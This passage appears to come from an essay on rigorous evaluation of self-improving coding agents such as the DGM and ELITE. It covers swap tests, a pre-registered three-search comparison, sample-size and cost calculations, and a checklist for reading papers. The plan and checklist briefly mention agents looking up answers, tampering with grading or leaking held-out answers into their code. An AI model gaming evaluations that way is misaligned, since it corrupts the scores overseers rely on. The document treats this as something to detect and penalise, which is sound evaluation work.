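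The original improver had a median score of zero over five runs. Improvers from the DGM runs with adapted instructions also scored about zero, while those from the hyperagent runs scored well above zero. In a further test, nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred improver rather than the task-solving code that came with it. This is the most direct evidence so far that an agent can become better at improving agents and apply that skill to new tasks.

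This result is less damaging to the DGM than it looks, because the DGM's improvers still received their instructions through a fixed step written for coding, which was likely to hold back any improver on mathematics grading. They may have become better at improving coding agents, but testing that would require coding tasks.

For a DGM-like system, a swap test, which gives earlier and later agents the same system to improve, could work as follows.

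1. Freeze the starting agent and the final agents from several independent runs. A single final agent would show only how one run turned out.

2. Choose ten parents that none of these improvers wrote. They should already have the usual editing tools. Otherwise a final agent could simply copy its own tools into them, since its prompt describes how those tools work.

3. Write one diagnosis for each parent and give every improver the same text, language model and spending limit. If the claim covers diagnosis too, repeat the test with each improver diagnosing the failures itself.

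4. Have the starting agent write four separate changes for each parent, and divide another four among the final agents. This produces 40 changes on each side.

5. Score the parents and all 80 modified agents on tasks from outside the original searches. Report the share that still work and the average gain over the parent. Count a broken agent as no gain, because a search would discard it and keep the parent. Leaving broken agents out would favour an improver that often fails.

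If the true gains vary by about 8 points and scoring on 60 tasks adds an error of about 6 points, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of a little over 2 points. Scoring the 80 modified agents would cost about $28,000 on SWE-bench at the DGM's prices, but $400 on Polyglot with o3-mini. If there are several final agents, the calculation should also allow for differences between runs.

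Comparing the shares of working agents requires a larger sample. About 100 changes from each side would give an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the DGM's (51.3% against 32.5%). Ten tasks per agent would be enough, because the test only has to show whether the agent can still edit code.

The result can disagree with the fixed-improver control. If later agents write better changes but the two searches perform equally well, the skill is real and something else is limiting the search, perhaps the diagnoses. If later agents write no better changes but the self-modifying search still wins, luck in a few runs is a likely explanation. Another is that the changes help only after several more modifications, which a single-step test can't detect. Letting each frozen improver make 50 modifications in a row, as *Hyperagents* does, would test this second explanation.

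## A comparison designed from start to finish

The DGM finished 10 or 11 points ahead of its fixed-improver control, but that comparison used a weak starting agent and mostly one run of each search. A better experiment would start from a strong agent and test whether self-modification beats both a fixed improver and independent sampling. The researchers should settle every choice before the first run, because a choice made after seeing scores can favour one search.

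### The advance plan

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Final agents from the self-modifying search solve more held-out tasks than final agents from either rival search. The smallest gap of interest is 5 points. |
| Starting agent | Mini-SWE-agent, in one recorded version |
| Search 1: self-modification | Each parent rewrites its own code |
| Search 2: fixed improver | The starting agent writes every change |
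| Search 3: independent sampling | The starting agent writes every variant from its own original code and sees no other variant |
| Runs | Five per search, all reported, including any that crash |
| Language model | One version of one inexpensive model diagnoses failures, writes changes and solves tasks |
| Tasks | 60 search tasks, 60 for choosing among finalists, and 630 held-out tasks from other projects |
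| Budget | The same number of dollars for every run, enough for about 80 variants scored on 60 tasks. Broken variants count. |
| Keeping changes | Searches 1 and 2 keep every variant that runs and can edit code, and draw parents by the DGM's rule. At the end of every run, the top five attempt the 60 selection tasks, and the best new score decides. |
| Cheating | An attempt that looks up the answer or tampers with the grading counts as a failure. If a new loophole appears, the researchers close it and rescore all three searches. |
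| Main measure | Average pass@1 on the held-out tasks over the five final agents of each search, with the cost per task beside it |

The starting agent is mini-SWE-agent, which people already use, so any gain is an improvement over an agent they could download. All three searches get the same instructions for writing changes, as Gideoni and colleagues recommend. A search without an archive would need a stricter rule for keeping changes, such as ZayxShawn's PACE, with both settings fixed in advance.

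The researchers compare the averages with Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two searches vary equally from run to run. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends it when there are only a few runs. The hypothesis holds only if self-modification beats both rivals, so each of the two tests can use the full 5% level. Researchers who would also announce a win over just one rival should use 2.5% for each test.

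The starting agent takes the final test twice, once with one attempt per task and once with three. This shows how much extra spending can improve the score without a search, and the improvement can be large. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared repeated attempts with scaffold rewriting on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Three models averaged 68.2% with one attempt, 72.3% when they made five attempts and picked their own best answer, and 67.4% after five rounds of scaffold rewriting.

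Finding 630 held-out tasks is difficult. Polyglot and SWE-bench Verified are too small, and only about 510 of SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks are sound by OpenAI's estimate. Those 510 could supply the 120 search and selection tasks and 390 of the held-out ones. The other 240 would have to be recent bug reports, collected the way Liang and colleagues did. These bug reports would also show whether the gain holds on tasks newer than the model's training data.

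Before the final test, someone should search the final agents' code for leaked answers. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) lists things to look for, including the names of held-out tasks, tuned parameter values and suspiciously precise numbers that could have come from an answer key.

### How many held-out tasks

As with PACE, only the tasks on which the two agents' results differ help to tell them apart. Let d be the share of such tasks and g the true gain. The number of tasks needed is

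n = (1.96√d + 0.842√(d − g²))² / g².

This comes from scoring each task 1 if only the new agent solves it, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the gain. Their variance is d if the agents are equally good and d − g² if the gain is real. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power, the chance of detecting the gain if it exists, at 80%.

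| Gain | Tasks with different results | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 25% | 194 |
| 5 points | 20% | 626 |
| 5 points | 30% | 940 |
| 5 points (50% to 55%), unpaired | — | about 1,560 per agent |

In the second row, the agents would differ on about 125 tasks, with the new agent winning roughly 78 and losing 47. The last row is for an unpaired comparison, which treats the two scores as independent. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) uses a slightly simpler formula that gives 620 instead of 626. On 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, Kotawala found that pairing typically cut the number of questions needed by a factor of 2.15.

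Online calculators can mislead because many handle only unpaired comparisons, and users may try to correct the result by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two agents' results. In Kotawala's example, three of five common tools and formulas give 515 tasks after this correction, but the right answer is 1,028.

The value of d matters as much as the size of the gain. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a 3.0-point gain that was more informative than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions, because the systems behind the smaller gain rarely disagreed. To get a rough value for d, a tester can first run the starting agent twice on the search tasks and count the results that change. Two different agents will probably disagree at least that often.

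With very few tasks, a positive result may be impossible. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, points out that a paired test needs at least six changed results, all in the same direction, to reach the 5% level. On 60 tasks, that is a gain of 10 percentage points. Wins can come only from tasks that the starting agent fails, so if it fails five of the 60, even a perfect successor can't pass the test. Sethi found this problem in his own experiment, where a method for correcting wrong answers could have fixed at most four errors.

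Wang, Zhu and colleagues split their tasks properly but had few left for the final test. They searched on 45 Terminal-Bench tasks, chose the scaffold on 10 and tested it on the other 34, where the average gain across three models was exactly zero. If two agents get different results on about 20% of the tasks, or seven of the 34, a single comparison is significant only if the same agent wins all seven. Averaging over three models and two runs helps, but the test could still have missed a real gain of 5 points.

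The kind of task matters too. In a second experiment, on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a well-engineered scaffold and 77.5 when it could also rewrite that scaffold during each game, with the same limit on actions. This shows that a strong scaffold can still leave a lot of room for improvement on unfamiliar tasks, and that a null result on bug fixes would not rule out gains elsewhere. It isn't evidence of a generally better agent, because the changes suited one game at a time.

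### How many runs

Extra held-out tasks can't make up for missing runs, so the number of runs needs its own calculation.

With five runs per search, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a gap between the searches of about two standard deviations in final score. If scores vary as little as the DGM's did on Polyglot, where the standard deviation was 2.3 points, the detectable gap is just under 5 points. If the standard deviation is 5 points, the detectable gap is 10, and detecting a 5-point gap would take 17 runs per search. Five runs are therefore enough to test the hypothesis only if scores are fairly consistent from run to run. Otherwise, finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the searches perform equally well.

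Requiring five runs is in line with existing work. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) reports medians over five complete runs of each self-improving method and compares them at the same number of tokens. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* uses ten runs per condition.

### What the comparison costs

The three searches produce 1,200 variants, and scoring them all on 60 tasks each takes 72,000 attempts. The table uses the DGM's two prices for 60 tasks.

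| Spending | Attempts | At $5 per 60 | At $350 per 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring 1,200 variants | 72,000 | $6,000 | $420,000 |
| Rescoring the top five of each run | 4,500 | $375 | $26,250 |
| Final test of 15 agents | 9,450 | $788 | $55,125 |
| Final test of the starting agent, with one and three attempts | 2,520 | $210 | $14,700 |
| Total | 88,470 | about $7,400 | about $516,000 |

Writing the changes costs extra. In the DGM's SWE-bench run, diagnoses and modifications cost at most about $5,400 for 80 variants. At that rate, 1,200 variants could add as much as $81,000 to the higher total.

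Keeping costs low no longer requires short exercises. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* reports a DGM run on SWE-Bench Pro that made 810 task attempts for about $45 using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an inexpensive model. That is $3.33 per 60 attempts, including the modifications. At that rate, the whole plan would cost about $5,000.

A group that can't afford the plan should make cuts in the order below. Each saving is a share of the full total, and the savings overlap, so they can't be added.

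| Cut | Saving | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Try each variant on 10 tasks and drop the broken ones | about 33%, if half are broken | No claim |
| Produce 40 variants per run instead of 80 | 41% | Any claim about longer searches |
| Drop independent sampling | 32% | The claim that the search beats picking the best of many separate changes |
| Three runs per search instead of five | 39% | Gaps smaller than about three standard deviations between runs |
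| Drop the fixed improver | 32% | The claim that self-modification caused the gain |

Cutting the held-out tasks from 630 to 194 isn't worthwhile, because it would save only 9% and the experiment could no longer reliably test for a 5-point gain. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* suggests another way to save. It reports that scoring variants took most of the time, so the method also uses a language model's comparisons of pairs of code changes alongside the scores. Searches 1 and 2 could both do this, but the experiment would then test a different kind of search.

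### Judging a recent comparison

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, published in November 2026, introduces ELITE, a search that never scores its variants on benchmark tasks. In each of ten rounds, the agent proposes seven improvements to its own code and makes each one in a separate copy. It then studies the copies that pass basic checks and writes a new version that combines their compatible ideas. The new version replaces the old one if it runs and calls its tools correctly.

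The researchers compared ELITE with the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The table shows averages over three runs of each search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| | SWE-Bench Pro (60 tasks) | SWE-bench Verified (50) | Polyglot (50) | Task attempts in the search | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | — | — |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |
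| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |

Much of the comparison follows the plan. All three searches start from the same scaffold, and one model both writes the changes and solves the tasks. The researchers treat each complete run as one data point, publish every run's score, list the tasks and report what each search cost. They also say that the budgets were not matched. The DGM made about 25 modifications and ELITE made about 80, but the DGM spent more than five times as much money, so ELITE did not win by spending more.

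The SWE-Bench Pro column can't be used to rank the methods, because the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used those 60 tasks to guide their searches and ELITE did not. The other two columns are fairer. ELITE leads the Huxley-Gödel Machine by 8.0 points on SWE-bench Verified (95% interval about 1 to 15) and by 4.7 points on Polyglot (95% interval about 0 to 9.5). It leads the DGM by more on both.

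Those intervals account for chance differences between runs but not for the choice of tasks. A lead of 8 points is four tasks out of 50, and on another 50 it could easily be two or three tasks larger or smaller. The scores also vary surprisingly little, with a standard deviation below 2 points in seven of the nine sets of three runs. Bjarnason and colleagues' results suggest that just rescoring one agent on so few tasks would typically give a standard deviation of more than 4. The newer model may be more consistent, or the similar scores may be luck. Scoring one final agent several times would help to determine which.

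Oddly, the DGM gained 27 points on its search tasks and nothing on the other two benchmarks. It may have overfit to those tasks. But ELITE gained almost as much on SWE-Bench Pro without using them, so repairs to the scaffold may help more on that benchmark. The researchers could find out by testing all nine final agents on 60 other SWE-Bench Pro tasks, which would cost about $30 at their prices.

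The scores on that benchmark are well above the 70% or so that agents could reach on sound tasks alone, so either these 60 tasks are better than average or the agents passed some broken ones.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns self-modification, because the paper has no fixed-improver control. In the one run it traces in detail, the score rose from 60.0% to 81.7% at the first accepted change and ended at 86.7%. The unmodified starting agent wrote that first change, so about four-fifths of the gain did not depend on an improved improver. The best of the seven separate copies from that round scored 83.3%, only two tasks below the final agent. The starting agent could edit files only by overwriting them whole, the same weakness as the DGM's starting agent, so one would expect a quick early gain.

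A run that started from mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5 is more interesting, because it suggests that ELITE can improve an agent people already use. The first accepted change added one task out of 60, but by the end of the run the score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 71.7% to 83.3%. SWE-bench Verified rose from 70.0% to 78.0% and Polyglot from 72.0% to 78.0%. But this is a single run without a rival search for comparison, and the seven-task gain on SWE-Bench Pro is significant only if the final agent failed no more than one task that the starting agent had solved. The starting score on SWE-bench Verified is also suspiciously low, since mini-SWE-agent scored 70.6% on the full benchmark with the much older Claude Sonnet 4.5. Faulty tasks or a mistake in the set-up could explain it.

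The results with a second model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, add little evidence about the ranking. ELITE again had three runs, but each rival had only one. ELITE's lead on SWE-bench Verified was 2.7 points, or little more than one task.

The researchers may also have used the test tasks to choose their settings. They tried three, five, seven and nine proposals per round. Seven, their default, scored highest on both SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, and the paper doesn't explain how they chose it. With five or nine proposals, ELITE would still have beaten both rivals on both benchmarks, but with three it would have fallen behind them on Polyglot.

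### What to look for in a paper

1. Find the exact claim. It may be that the final agent is better, that the search method is better, or that self-modification caused the gain.
2. Look up what a good public agent scored with the same model. If the starting agent scored far less, expect much of the gain to come from basic repairs.
3. Check that the model stayed the same from the first score to the last, and note which model diagnosed failures, wrote changes and solved tasks.
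4. Find the score on tasks that played no part in the search or in choosing its settings. Ignore the headline if it comes from the search tasks.
5. Convert the gain into a number of tasks. On 60 tasks, fewer than six is never significant in a paired test.
6. Count complete runs of every method, including the controls. Repeated scoring of one final agent doesn't count.
7. For a claim about the search method, look for independent sampling on the same budget, and check whether the budget counts variants, tokens or dollars.
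8. For a claim about self-modification, look for a fixed improver. For a claim that later agents are better improvers, look for a swap test.
9. See whether the starting agent got as many attempts per task as the final agent.
10. Look for the search cost and the cost per task, with the date of the prices.
11. Compare the age of the tasks with the model's training data, and check whether agents could reach the internet or the project's later history.
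12. Find out who read the logs, what counted as cheating and how it affected the score.
13. Check that the code, the task list and the result of every run are public. If only averages are available, nobody else can repeat the paired test.
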